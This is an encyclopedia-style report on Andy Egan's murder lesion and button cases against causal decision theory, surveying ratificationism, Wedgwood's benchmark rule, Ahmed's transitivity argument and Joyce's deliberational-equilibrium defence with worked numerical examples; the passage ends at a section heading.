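# The murder lesion: Andy Egan's counterexample to causal decision theory

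## The murder lesion and Egan's argument

The murder lesion is a thought experiment in decision theory, the part of philosophy that asks what an agent should do when she is unsure how her choices will turn out. A woman is thinking of shooting a man. She is a good shot and would probably hit him. She also knows of a brain lesion that inclines people to murder and ruins their aim, so a decision to shoot would be a sign that she has the lesion and will miss. Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) uses the story against causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal results, holding fixed one's credences (degrees of belief, measured from 0 to 1) about what one's acts would cause. Egan argued that CDT endorses shooting and that shooting is irrational.

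Many philosophers, including Egan, had accepted CDT because of counterexamples to its rival, evidential decision theory. Egan's argument against CDT has the same form as those counterexamples and is hard to understand without them.

### Evidence and causes

The rival to causal decision theory is evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act that would give one the best expected outcome, given that one performs it. Roughly, one should do whatever one would be happiest to learn one had done. This is usually excellent advice, but it seems to go wrong when an act is a symptom of something bad that it does not cause.

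The standard example is the Smoking Lesion, in which Susan is deciding whether to smoke. In her world, smoking is correlated with lung cancer, but only because an underlying condition tends to cause both. Smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, both among people who have the condition and among people who lack it. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she is going to get cancer, so it seems clear that she should smoke.

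An example with invented numbers shows why EDT gives a different answer. Suppose she values cancer at −100 and the pleasure of smoking at 1. Her credence that she has or will get cancer is 0.3, but it is 0.6 given that she smokes and 0.1 given that she doesn't. EDT then values smoking at 1 − 60 = −59 and abstaining at −10, so it recommends abstaining, even though abstaining would not improve her health.

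The formulas for the two theories differ in a single term. Both divide up the possibilities by what the philosopher David Lewis called dependency hypotheses: full statements of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does. Write c for credence, v for value and K for a dependency hypothesis, and sum over all the Ks:

EDT value of act A = Σ c(K | A) × v(K & A)

CDT value of act A = Σ c(K) × v(K & A)

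The upright bar means "given". EDT weights each hypothesis by the agent's credence in it given that she does A, so she uses a separate set of weights for each act. CDT weights each hypothesis by her credence in it without supposing that she does any particular act, so she uses the same weights for every act. Susan's credence in cancer is 0.3, so by the CDT formula smoking is worth 1 − 30 = −29 and abstaining is worth −30. Smoking would be worth one point more than abstaining whatever her credence in cancer was.

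Philosophers have debated the same difference mostly through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A reliable predictor has already put either a million dollars or nothing into a closed box. Next to it is an open box holding a thousand dollars. You may take the closed box alone or take both, and the million is there only if the predictor expected you to take the closed box alone. EDT recommends taking one box, because doing so is excellent evidence that the million is inside. CDT recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the closed box, and either way you get a thousand dollars more by taking both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory*, the most common objection to CDT is that taking both boxes is the wrong answer. Egan doesn't press that objection. He accepts CDT's verdict about Susan and looks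 for a different problem with the theory.

### Mary, Alfred and the button

In Egan's case, Mary is debating whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. If she shoots and hits, things will go very well for her. If she shoots and misses, they will go very badly, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts on his life and resents them. If she does nothing, her life will be tolerable. Mary has been practising and her gun is accurate, so she thinks it very likely that she would hit if she shot. She is also fairly confident that she won't shoot. However, a certain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and a shaking hand. Most people who shoot have this lesion, so most of them miss.

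Egan assigns a value of 10 to a hit, −10 to a miss and 0 to not shooting. The argument depends on Mary's credence in the conditional "if I were to shoot, I would hit". Her present credence in it is above one half, but her credence in it given that she shoots is below one half. These are consistent because her present credence also takes in the possibilities in which she never fires and has no lesion. The lower figure doesn't have to be stipulated separately. If Mary shoots, and would hit if she shot, then she hits. So her credence in the conditional, given that she shoots, can't be higher than her credence that she hits, given that she shoots, which is low because most shooters have the lesion.

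CDT uses her current credence, h. The value of shooting is 10h − 10(1 − h), which is positive whenever h is above one half, so CDT ranks shooting over not shooting. Replacing h with the lower, conditional credence makes the value of shooting negative.

A second case, which David Braddon-Mitchell suggested to Egan, has the same structure. Paul can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he would far rather live alongside psychopaths than die. He is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. As long as Paul thinks he is unlikely to be a psychopath, the causal calculation favours pressing. But if he presses it, he is very probably a psychopath and will die with the others.

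### Joyce's numbers

Egan's original case only bounds Mary's credences, putting some above a half and others below. *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, James Joyce's 2012 defence of CDT, supplied exact figures and changed the story to match. The despot and the percentages that often appear in later retellings come from Joyce's version. Because the exact figures make it easy to compare verdicts on the case, this report uses his version as its running example from here on.

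Alfred is now a despot, and you have a gun aimed at his head. You have no moral qualms about killing him; you care only about whether your fellow citizens end up better off. If you hit, the Crown Prince succeeds and life improves, which is worth 10. If you miss, Alfred takes it out on the country, which is worth −30. If you don't shoot, nothing changes, and that is worth 0. You are a random member of a population in which 20% of people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of those who lack it, only 10% shoot, and they always hit. Your initial credences follow from this:

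| | Lesion | No lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 0.16 (a miss, −30) | 0.08 (a hit, 10) | 0.24 |
| Refrain | 0.04 (no change, 0) | 0.72 (no change, 0) | 0.76 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Whether you have the lesion settles what a shot would do, so "lesion" and "no lesion" can serve as the dependency hypotheses. On your initial credences the CDT value of shooting is

0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2,

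against 0 for refraining. For EDT one needs the credence that you have the lesion given that you shoot, which is 0.16 / 0.24, or 2/3. The EDT value of shooting is therefore

2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10 ≈ −16.7,

again against 0.

The causal calculation favors shooting only narrowly. If p is your credence that you have the lesion, a shot is worth 10 − 40p, which reaches zero at p = 0.25. You start at p = 0.2, where a shot is worth 2. Supposing that you shoot raises p well above 0.25. Supposing that you refrain lowers it to 0.04 / 0.76, or about 0.05, at which a shot would be worth about 7.9. Whichever option you settle on, you gain evidence that the other would have been better. The argument against CDT depends on the initial figure of 2, but Joyce denies that CDT, properly applied, directs anyone to act on it.

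### The argument

Egan's reasoning runs as follows.

1. It is irrational for Mary to shoot (and for Paul to press).
2. CDT endorses shooting (and pressing).
3. The correct theory of rational decision endorses no irrational acts.
4. So CDT is not the correct theory of rational decision.

The same argument, with Susan in place of Mary and EDT in place of CDT, led many people to adopt CDT. A causal decision theorist who relied on that argument can't reasonably object to its form here. Critics had also accused EDT of recommending a policy of managing the news, that is, of choosing acts because they would be good news. Egan makes a parallel charge against CDT, that it recommends a policy of performing acts that one confidently expects to make things worse.

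The formula supports the second premise because CDT ignores what an act indicates about the agent's condition. This same feature lets Susan smoke, and it does her no harm because smoking comes out one point ahead whether or not she has the condition, even though the condition affects how well her life will go. Mary's condition, however, determines what the bullet does, and therefore which option is better. Joyce illustrates the difference by changing one payoff in the despot case. If a near miss would chasten Alfred and make him slightly less repressive for a day, a miss is worth 1 instead of −30. A shot is then worth 10 − 9p, which is positive for every possible p, so you can ignore the lesion, which you can't do with the original payoffs.

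Egan supports the first premise with a general principle and an appeal to intuition. The principle is that, of two options, it is irrational to choose the one that you "confidently expect will cause the worse outcome". He grants that this has exceptions, since an option that will probably turn out badly can be worth taking if the unlikely good result is good enough. In the running example, if Mary accepts the 2/3 chance of having the lesion, a miss contributes −20 to the value of shooting. If a hit were worth more than 60 instead of 10, its one-third chance would outweigh that, and shooting would be reasonable even though she expected to miss. So the principle has to concern expected value, not just likelihood. Its verdict then depends on whether the expectation is based on the credences Mary has before she decides or the ones she has on the supposition that she shoots.

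Intuitions about the murder lesion vary more than the case's fame suggests. Egan asks readers to set their theories aside, imagine being Mary, and consider whether they would shoot. He reports that some people don't find it clearly irrational for her to shoot, whereas nearly everyone finds it irrational for Paul to press the button. He thinks both cases are counterexamples to CDT, and notes that one is enough. But a mistake in the button case would kill Paul. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that considering risk aversion may make the button less of a problem for causal decision theorists. If people refuse to press partly because they dislike gambling with their lives, their refusal is weaker evidence that CDT handles the credences wrongly. Opinion is divided about Mary's case, where the stakes are even, with payoffs of 10 and −10.

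Egan has two further kinds of example, in which the agent is close to certain of failure. In the first, suppose you own a time machine, there is only one timeline, and you want to save a document that people think was lost in the fire at the library of Alexandria. You could smuggle it out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. You are competent and well equipped, so you may believe that if you tried to prevent the fire, you would succeed. But you know that the fire happened, and hence that any attempt to prevent it will fail. In the second, an oracle foretells that a rabid dog will bite you. The sensible response is to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, and it would be silly to try to prevent the bite by poisoning the neighbours' dogs. These examples make the principle look very attractive. But they depend on what would happen if somebody tried to change a known past or avert a known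 future, and intuitions about that are unsteady. The argument relies mostly on the cases of Mary and Paul.

Egan thinks EDT gives the wrong answer in Susan's case and CDT gives the wrong answer in Mary's, but he says he has no theory to replace them. A successor would have to permit Susan to smoke and forbid Mary to shoot.

### Older cases of the same kind

Philosophers knew of such self-undermining choices long before 2007. In the 1978 paper that first set out CDT in print, Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death tells him that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. Deciding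 on Aleppo would give the man strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo and that he should stay in Damascus, while deciding to stay would give him equally strong evidence that he should go.

The two cities are on a par in that story. In 1984 Reed Richter described versions in which they are not, and Brad Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) notes that such versions are easy to construct. For example, making the journey a little unpleasant gives staying a slight advantage whatever the book contains. Richter used unstable cases to argue against CDT, and Melissa Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* credits him with anticipating the 2007 examples. Joyce classes the murder lesion as an asymmetric Death in Damascus. I think its new feature was that intuition favours one option. Many people feel that Mary should leave the gun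 alone, whereas few feel that either Aleppo or Damascus is the sensible answer, so the older story shows at most that CDT gives no steady advice.

### Which Mary?

In 2010 John Cantwell objected that the intuition and the theory are about different situations. CDT evaluates shooting under the case's initial description, on which Mary probably has no lesion and would probably hit. The intuition that shooting is irrational relies on another description, on which she probably has the lesion and will probably miss. These descriptions are inconsistent. In the running example, the credence that she has the lesion is 0.2 on the first and 2/3 on the second. If each verdict is right for its own description, there is no counterexample.

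Armendt makes a similar complaint, based on how Mary's beliefs change over time. At the start she thinks that she would hit, and CDT recommends shooting. As she becomes inclined to shoot, she gains evidence of the lesion and begins to expect a miss. CDT's recommendations depend on current credences, so by then it recommends refraining. At a credence of 2/3, the causal value of shooting is −16.7, the same as its evidential value. In Armendt's view, Egan takes what CDT recommends given Mary's earlier beliefs and judges it by her later ones.

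This works against the principle as worded, because CDT never recommends an act that Mary expects, given her credences at the time, to do worse than the alternative. The charge of a bad policy fails if "confidently expect" refers to what she believes when CDT gives its recommendation.

I doubt that it disposes of the worry behind the wording, though. Mary can see the problem before her beliefs change. She starts with both a credence of 2/3 given shooting and an unconditional credence of 0.2, which are consistent and follow from the same table. So before she leans either way, she can tell that if she shoots, she will then expect the act to go badly. The CDT formula leaves out that conditional credence, and one can ask whether it should. Cantwell conceded that CDT can recommend acts that look inferior once one has decided on them, and he treated this as a real problem about how intentions hold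 together over time. His remedy was to regard decision theory as a theory of rational decision-making, not of rational acts. Bales (2020) argues along related lines that the objection to CDT fails given a certain view of which options decision theory evaluates, together with Michael Bratman's popular account of intentions.

The obvious way to let the conditional credence in is to replace Mary's credence in "if I were to shoot, I would hit" with her credence in that same conditional given that she shoots. Fusco finds this quite appealing, because Mary will soon know what she has done, and people should generally defer to their better-informed future selves. But this change turns CDT into EDT. Among the possibilities in which Mary shoots, the conditional is true in exactly those in which she hits, so her credence in the conditional given that she shoots is just her credence that she hits given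 that she shoots. Fusco proves that the same change also turns Lewis's version of CDT, which uses the chances an act would produce instead of definite outcomes, into EDT. Under the amended rule, Mary should not shoot, and Susan should not smoke either.

You can avoid the collapse by comparing both options under the same supposition about what you have decided. Ratifiability requires this, since an act is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected value on the supposition that you have decided on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this approach and treats the murder lesion as a reason not to ignore the evidence an option provides, rather than a reason to reject CDT, though CDT still has a problem to solve. Shooting is not ratifiable, because if you suppose that you have decided to shoot, shooting is worth −16.7 and refraining is worth 0. But refraining is not ratifiable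 either, because if you suppose that you have decided to refrain, shooting is worth about 7.9.

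## Ratificationism and Ahmed's defence of the causal verdict

To satisfy Egan, a theory would have to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and not shooting Alfred. Ratifiability looks promising because it meets the first requirement. Whichever choice you suppose you have made, taking both boxes is a thousand dollars better, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. The same reasoning permits Susan to smoke.

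The idea comes from Richard Jeffrey, although Skyrms (1990) observed that it had no precise definition in Jeffrey's system. To test an act A using the CDT formula, we replace each credence c(K) with c(K | you have decided on A) and calculate the expected utility of every option with these weights. A is ratifiable if no other option does better. Neither of Mary's options passes. If she has decided to shoot, shooting scores 16.7 less than refraining, and if she has decided to refrain, refraining scores 7.9 less than shooting. If only ratifiable acts are rational, Mary has no rational choice. Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, complains that the requirement gives no verdict in just the cases it was meant to address, though he adds that every existing version of decision theory gives no verdict in some cases.

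Egan considered a rule that always gives an answer, which he called lexical ratificationism. It ranks every ratifiable act above every unratifiable one and uses EDT within each group. If no act is ratifiable, you should therefore follow EDT, as *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), a blog post on Egan's paper, explains. Mary has no ratifiable act, and by EDT she should refrain.

That is the verdict Egan wanted, but it comes from a theory he had already rejected because of Susan. Schwarz illustrates the danger with an example. You may open a black box or a white box, both already filled by a nearly perfect predictor. If she expected you to open the black box, she put two dollars in the black box and a million in the white one. If she expected you to open the white box, she put one dollar in the white box and a thousand in the black one. Neither act is ratifiable, and EDT favours the black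 box by two dollars to one. Yet as you reach for the black box, you are almost certain that the white one holds a million, and you are right. Schwarz thinks this is as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He thinks a rational agent would stay undecided between the two boxes.

### Gupta's smokers

Egan gave up the lexical rule because of an objection from Anil Gupta. In Gupta's example, a woman can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or abstain. People who end up choosing cigars tend to have a condition that would make cigarettes better for them than cigars, and abstaining much worse. People who end up choosing cigarettes tend to have a condition that would make cigars better for them than cigarettes, and abstaining much worse. People who abstain tend to be best off abstaining. The payoffs below are illustrative and based on the assumption that the final choice is conclusive evidence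 of the condition.

| Condition | Cigars | Cigarettes | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| That of cigar choosers | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| That of cigarette choosers | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| That of abstainers | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing either cigars or cigarettes is evidence that the other would be better. Only abstaining is ratifiable, so the lexical rule recommends it. But abstaining yields 1, while people who smoke either product get 8. EDT therefore favours smoking, and so does CDT unless the woman is already at least 90% sure that she has the abstainers' condition. The lexical rule here conflicts with both of the theories it was supposed to improve on.

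Schwarz traces the objection to Brian Skyrms, who raised it in 1984. Schwarz illustrates it by adding a third option to his black and white boxes, opening neither and receiving one cent. If the predictor expected you to open neither, she left both boxes empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable act, although opening either box would bring you at least a dollar.

*Problems for Decision Theories* defends abstaining. The evidence in Gupta's case has to be the final decision, because otherwise a woman who noticed that she was leaning towards cigars could switch to cigarettes and get 10. So if ratificationism persuades her to abstain, she has strong evidence that abstaining is best for her. Egan replied that a theory of rational choice should also tell us when to criticise other people. It would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker that she should have abstained, since abstaining would probably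 have harmed her. The woman herself also faces a difficulty, because she gets her evidence for the abstainers' condition by settling on abstaining, and until she is nearly sure that she has the condition, both CDT and EDT give her reason to smoke.

Egan went too far in concluding that Gupta's case refutes every form of ratificationism. In 2011 Johan Gustafsson published a revised version that he argued gives the intuitive verdicts on Susan, Paul and Gupta's smoker. It relaxes the test so that an option passes if it is best on the supposition that you have decided on some available option, not necessarily the same one. You then discard the options that fail, repeat the test on the rest, and use EDT to rank the survivors.

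In the table, cigars are best for people who choose cigarettes, cigarettes for people who choose cigars, and abstaining for people who abstain, so all three options survive. EDT then ranks either form of smoking, at 8, above abstaining, at 1. One-boxing is never best, so it is eliminated at the first step. Both of Mary's options survive, because each is best supposing she has decided on the other, and EDT then recommends refraining. However, the black and white boxes also both survive, so under this rule you still take the two dollars and leave what is almost certainly a million.

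### Fusco's proof

The more direct remedy, letting Mary use her credence in "if I were to shoot, I would hit" given that she shoots, fails because it turns CDT back into EDT. The formal proof that Fusco gives uses a result that Gibbard and Harper had already published in their 1978 paper. Write A → S for "if I were to do A, S would result". The proof needs two principles:

- If A → S is true and you do A, then S is true.
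- Either A → S is true or A → not-S is true.

Suppose that you do A and S comes about. Then A → not-S can't be true, because by the first principle S would be false. So by the second principle A → S is true. Hence, among the possibilities in which you do A, A → S holds in exactly those in which S holds. It follows that

c(A → S | A) = c((A → S) & A) / c(A) = c(S & A) / c(A) = c(S | A).

The last term is the credence that EDT uses.

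The second principle is open to doubt. If nobody ever flips a fair coin, it seems odd to insist that it would have landed heads or that it would have landed tails. David Lewis rejected the principle for this reason, but a similar proof works for his version of CDT, which uses chances.

Fusco suggests that a causal decision theorist should instead question how Mary will revise her beliefs. Egan's argument relies on conditionalization, the rule that when you learn something, your new credence in any claim should be your old credence in it given what you learned. This rule seems wrong for some claims. If you learn that it might rain, for example, your credence in rain should be above zero, but conditionalization as ordinarily used doesn't guarantee that. The rule may also be wrong for claims about the chances an act would produce. If so, Mary's credence in those claims after she shoots needn't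 match her present credence in them given that she shoots, though Fusco describes this as only a start.

### Wedgwood's benchmarks

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood keeps EDT's conditional credences but multiplies them by a measure of how each option compares with the others within a given state. The title refers to Gandalf telling Frodo that people don't get to choose the times they live in, only what to do with the time they have. Similarly, Wedgwood argues, you can't affect which state of the world you are in, so it shouldn't matter whether your choice would be a sign of a good state or a bad one.

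Wedgwood argues for conditional credences by analogy with belief. Your evidence might make it almost certain that it is raining and that you don't believe it is raining. You still shouldn't believe that combined claim, because it would be false if you did. So you should assess a belief by how probable it is on the supposition that you hold it, and he thinks something similar is true of choices.

With two options, the method is to take the average of their payoffs in each state as a benchmark. An option's comparative value in a state is the amount by which it exceeds or falls short of the benchmark. You weight these amounts by your credence in each state given that you choose the option, and pick the option with the higher total. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is always $500 above the benchmark and one-boxing is always $500 below it, so you take both boxes. In the running example, the benchmark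 is −15 if Mary has the lesion and 5 if she doesn't:

| | Lesion | No lesion | Total, given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −15 | 5 | −8.3 |
| Refrain | 15 | −5 | −3.9 |

On Wedgwood's theory, Mary should refrain, so the theory gives both verdicts Egan wanted. Fusco's proof doesn't affect it, because the proof concerns credences and Wedgwood already accepts EDT's credences. His theory differs from EDT in how it measures value.

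The totals are half of −16.7 and half of −7.9, the margins from the ratifiability test. To apply Wedgwood's rule to two options, you work out how much better the alternative to each would be, supposing you have chosen that option, and pick the one with the smaller shortfall. For Schwarz's boxes, the rule recommends the white one, since choosing it means missing out on $999 rather than almost a million.

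But Wedgwood's rule doesn't always imply that Mary should refrain. Suppose we keep Joyce's credences, leave the value of a hit at 10 and let the value of a miss be −x. Mary should shoot according to EDT if x is less than 5, according to Wedgwood's rule if x is less than about 17.8, and according to CDT if x is less than 40. In Egan's original story x is 10, so with Joyce's credences Wedgwood's rule implies that Mary should shoot. With Egan's payoffs, it implies that she should refrain only if her credence that a shot would miss given that she shoots and her credence that it would miss given that she refrains add up to more than 1. Egan's description doesn't guarantee this. Wedgwood's own worked example is the button, where he makes dying much worse than living alongside psychopaths.

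The method is harder to extend to more than two options. Dreadful options are always available, such as giving all your money to the politician you most despise, and including them in the average can lower the benchmark so much that the rule recommends what EDT would. Wedgwood therefore suggests leaving out options that you are virtually certain never to choose, as well as dominated options, those for which some other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. The rule then handles Gupta's case well. The benchmarks in the table are 6, 6 and 1/3, so either form of smoking scores 2 and abstaining scores 2/3.

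The main objection is that the rule makes the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available. Wedgwood gives an example with three boxes and two possible states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Credence in state 2, given the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $900 | 0.9 |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 | 0.9 |
| Box C | $0 | $1,800 | 0.1 |

Taken in pairs, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If all three are available, A is eliminated because C dominates it, and B then beats C. So you would choose A if A and B were the only options, but you would choose B if C were also available, even though you don't want C.

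Wedgwood replies that these are different situations and nobody can be in both. He holds that a theory of rational choice only has to rank the options an agent actually has, and he sees no reason why the ranking should stay the same when the options change. His position is consistent, but an argument by Arif Ahmed shows how much else one has to accept to hold it.

### Ahmed's argument

Ahmed argues in *Push the Button* (2012) that Paul should press. He says that if intuition is right about the button, then preferences in another case must violate transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. He considers this untenable and concludes that CDT stands. In *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, Noonan sets out an argument of the same form step by step.

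1. Paul can press a Blue Button, which kills all psychopaths but costs a small fee. Pressing it is no evidence of being a psychopath. If he is confident enough that he isn't one, he should press it.
2. There is also a Death's Head Button, which does the same thing for free, but pressing it is strong evidence of being a psychopath. Suppose Paul has to press one of the two. Whether or not he is a psychopath, the Death's Head Button saves him the fee. This is the reasoning that leads people to take both boxes, so a two-boxer should press the Death's Head Button.
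3. Now Paul can press either button or refrain. The Blue Button is still better than refraining, and the Death's Head Button is still better than the Blue Button. So unless every option is irrational, pressing the Death's Head Button is rational.
4. Take away the Blue Button, and what remains is Egan's case. Removing an inferior option can't make the Death's Head Button a worse choice than refraining.

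The same argument works for the running example if Mary has a pistol as well as her original gun, which we can call the rifle. The lesion would spoil her aim with either weapon, and using the pistol lowers her payoff by 1. But choosing the pistol is no more a sign of the lesion than refraining from shooting is.

| | Lesion | No lesion | Credence in the lesion, given the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
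| Rifle | −30 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Pistol | −31 | 9 | 0.05 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

If Mary can only fire the pistol or refrain, firing is worth about 6.9, so she should fire. If she has to use one of the weapons, the rifle is better by 1 whether or not she has the lesion. By transitivity, she should prefer the rifle to refraining, which Egan denies.

EDT avoids the circle by rejecting the second step. It values the pistol at 6.9, refraining at 0 and the rifle at −16.7. CDT avoids it by accepting the conclusion. At a credence of 0.2 in the lesion, it values the rifle at 2, the pistol at 1 and refraining at 0. Wedgwood's rule is circular because it ranks the rifle above the pistol, the pistol above refraining, and refraining above the rifle. When all three options are available, the rule eliminates the pistol because the rifle dominates it, and Mary refrains. So she would have paid to fire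 the pistol, but when someone offers her a rifle that does the same job for free, she fires neither. This is much harder to accept than the result about the three boxes.

The third step is the most questionable. In CDT, whether Mary should prefer the pistol to refraining depends on her current credence that she has the lesion. That credence is low when the pistol and refraining are her only options, but it rises if she starts to lean towards the rifle. At a credence of 2/3, the pistol is worth −17.7 and refraining is better. Noonan considers this point but insists that the original reason for preferring the costly option to refraining still holds, whatever the agent comes to believe she will do. That is plausible if, like Wedgwood, one evaluates each option using credences conditional on choosing it. But a causal decision theorist uses current credences, and so needn't agree.

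Another response is to take both boxes without relying on dominance. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe a predictor who tries to frustrate you. You can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The predictor has put $100 in whichever box she expected you not to take, or $50 in each if she expected you to take the envelope. The boxes always hold $100 between them, so on CDT at least one is worth $50 or more, and the envelope is never the best option. But Spencer and Wells think you should take it, and they argue that an option can be permissible even when another causally dominates it. If so, a two-boxer might choose the pistol from the full set of three options. Solomon thinks risk aversion explains the envelope's appeal and that the case is no new threat to CDT.

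### Why an evidentialist defends CDT

Ahmed's defence of CDT is surprising because he thinks the theory is false. In *Causal Decision Theory is false* he describes a choice between two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world causes you to take Bet 2. You can't change the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether or not P is true, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if the past determines everything you do, taking Bet 1 means P is false and you lose $1, whereas taking Bet 2 means P is true and you win $1.

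So Ahmed objects to Egan's argument but not to its conclusion. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if the Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, then Egan's cases don't either, and that Egan's cases add nothing to any existing arguments against it. This is a serious problem for Egan, who hoped to persuade people who already accepted CDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem. If Ahmed is right, those people should shoot and press, and anyone who finds that unacceptable should reconsider Newcomb's problem.

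Noonan draws the second conclusion. He agrees that if two-boxing is rational, so is pressing the button, but he thinks pressing is clearly irrational, so he rejects two-boxing. He argues that Paul is virtually certain not to get the outcome he wants, in which the psychopaths die and he survives. If Paul presses, he is almost certainly a psychopath and will die, and if he refrains, the psychopaths live. Noonan concludes that it isn't reasonable for Paul to give up an acceptable life for such an unlikely outcome. The argument is weaker in the running example, where Mary has a one-in-three chance of hitting if she shoots.

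Noonan also points out that the usual reason for two-boxing doesn't apply to the button. A two-boxer can say beforehand that taking both boxes will get her more than taking one would, whatever the closed box contains, but Paul can't say anything similar about pressing. Noonan concludes that nothing supports pressing, but a two-boxer could equally take this difference as a reason to treat the two cases differently. To rule that out, Noonan needs the argument from the Blue Button, including its doubtful third step.

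## Deliberation to equilibrium: Arntzenius and Joyce

Egan and Ahmed disagree about what the murder lesion proves, but both assume that, according to CDT, Mary should shoot. Joyce rejects this assumption. Mary starts with a credence of 0.2 that she has the lesion, and at that credence shooting is worth 2. When she works this out, she learns that shooting looks best to her. If she thinks she is free to do whatever she judges best, she should become more confident that she will shoot. Since shooting is a symptom of the lesion, she should also become more confident that she has it, which makes the value of 2 out of date.

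### Joyce's two principles

Joyce separates evaluating an act from acting on the evaluation. His first principle, Current Evaluation, is that an agent should always value her acts by the CDT formula, using the credences she has at the time. His second, Full Information, is that she should act on those values only if her credences reflect all the evidence that is freely available to her and relevant to what her acts would cause. Egan's argument relies on a stronger principle, that an agent must do whatever currently has the highest value even if she could easily learn more.

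Joyce compares Mary to a blackjack player who has seen her first card, a seven, but not her second. She should stand if her cards total at least 17 and otherwise ask for another. She correctly calculates that her chance of having at least 17 is 0.4, which favours asking. But it would be silly to act on that calculation when she can look at the second card without penalty. Mary's evaluation of shooting is like the second card, because she can consult it without penalty and it bears on whether she would hit.

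This evidence matters only if finding shooting attractive is a sign of the lesion. Suppose instead that a chance device in Mary's brain has a 20% chance of giving her the lesion at the moment she chooses. Her preferences are then no evidence of whether she has it, and shooting is like firing a gun that misfires one time in five. According to CDT, she should shoot, and Joyce agrees.

One might object that Mary gains no evidence by doing arithmetic on beliefs she already has. Joyce replies that a perfect reasoner would have done the arithmetic already, and so could never have had Mary's initial credences. With those credences, she would be in the odd position of thinking that shooting was her best option, that she was free to take it, and that she would probably not take it.

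Armendt also points out a limit to *Full Information*. Deliberation takes time, and when delay has a downside it can be rational to stop early. If Mary has to act at once, her credence in the lesion is still 0.2 and CDT recommends shooting. Armendt accepts this, since he judges CDT's advice by the beliefs she has at the time. So Joyce's defence doesn't help anyone who thinks it's irrational for Mary to shoot even when she has no time to deliberate.

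The idea that first impressions shouldn't settle a choice also appears in work on other problems. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can also bet on whether the predictor was right. According to Ahmed, an agent who makes the two choices one at a time will take one box if she initially thinks the predictor expected her to take two, and two if she initially thinks it expected her to take one. The paper objects that an impression formed before deliberation shouldn't determine the conclusion in this way.

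### Skyrms's model of deliberation

To work out where Mary's thinking would end, Joyce uses a model that Skyrms published in 1990. It repeats the following steps:

1. Mary values each act by the CDT formula, using her current credences.
2. She averages these values, weighting each by her credence that she will perform the act. Skyrms calls this average the status quo.
3. She raises her credence in acts worth more than the status quo and lowers her credence in acts worth less.
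4. She revises her credence in the lesion to match, and starts again.

Many rules would work for the third step. In Joyce's example, Mary updates her credence in each act by multiplying it by the act's value and dividing by the value of the status quo, on a scale where the worst outcome is zero. The worst outcome, a miss, is worth −30, so we add 30 to every value. Shooting is then worth 32, refraining is worth 30, and the status quo is worth 0.24 × 32 + 0.76 × 30 = 30.48. Her credence that she will shoot rises from 0.24 to 0.24 × 32 / 30.48, or about 0.252.

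For the fourth step, suppose that her credence in the lesion stays at 2/3 given that she shoots and 1/19 given that she refrains. If s is her credence that she will shoot, her credence in the lesion is (2/3)s + (1/19)(1 − s). The first few rounds go as follows, with the value of a shot back on the original scale:

| Round | Credence in shooting | Credence in the lesion | Value of a shot |
|---|---|---|---|
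| Start | 0.240 | 0.200 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.207 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.263 | 0.214 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.272 | 0.219 | 1.2 |
| Limit | 0.321 | 0.250 | 0 |

The changes get smaller as the value of a shot approaches the value of refraining. When the two are equal, Mary has no reason to revise her credences any further. She is then in deliberational equilibrium, the state in which more thought about the value of her options leaves her credences as they are. A shot is worth 10 − 40p, so the tie comes when her credence in the lesion, p, is 0.25. Her credence in shooting at that point comes from solving

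(2/3)s + (1/19)(1 − s) = 1/4,

which gives s = 9/28, or about 0.32.

The 0.25 figure depends only on the payoffs, but 9/28 also depends on the two conditional credences staying fixed, and Joyce doesn't insist that they do. Mary might instead hold fixed the rates at which people with and without the lesion shoot, 0.8 and 0.1. The tie would then come when her credence in shooting is 0.275. Joyce thinks this is incompatible with Mary seeing herself as free, because her credence in shooting could never exceed 0.8, even if the payoffs made shooting better whether or not she had the lesion.

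The rise from 0.2 to 0.25 is a little suspicious, because a rational agent shouldn't normally be able to predict which way her credences will move. Joyce can say that Mary's initial credences were defective. But Mary is a random member of a population in which 20% of people have the lesion. If everyone in that population reasoned as she does, they would all end up with a credence of 25%, which is too high.

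### Why both acts are permissible

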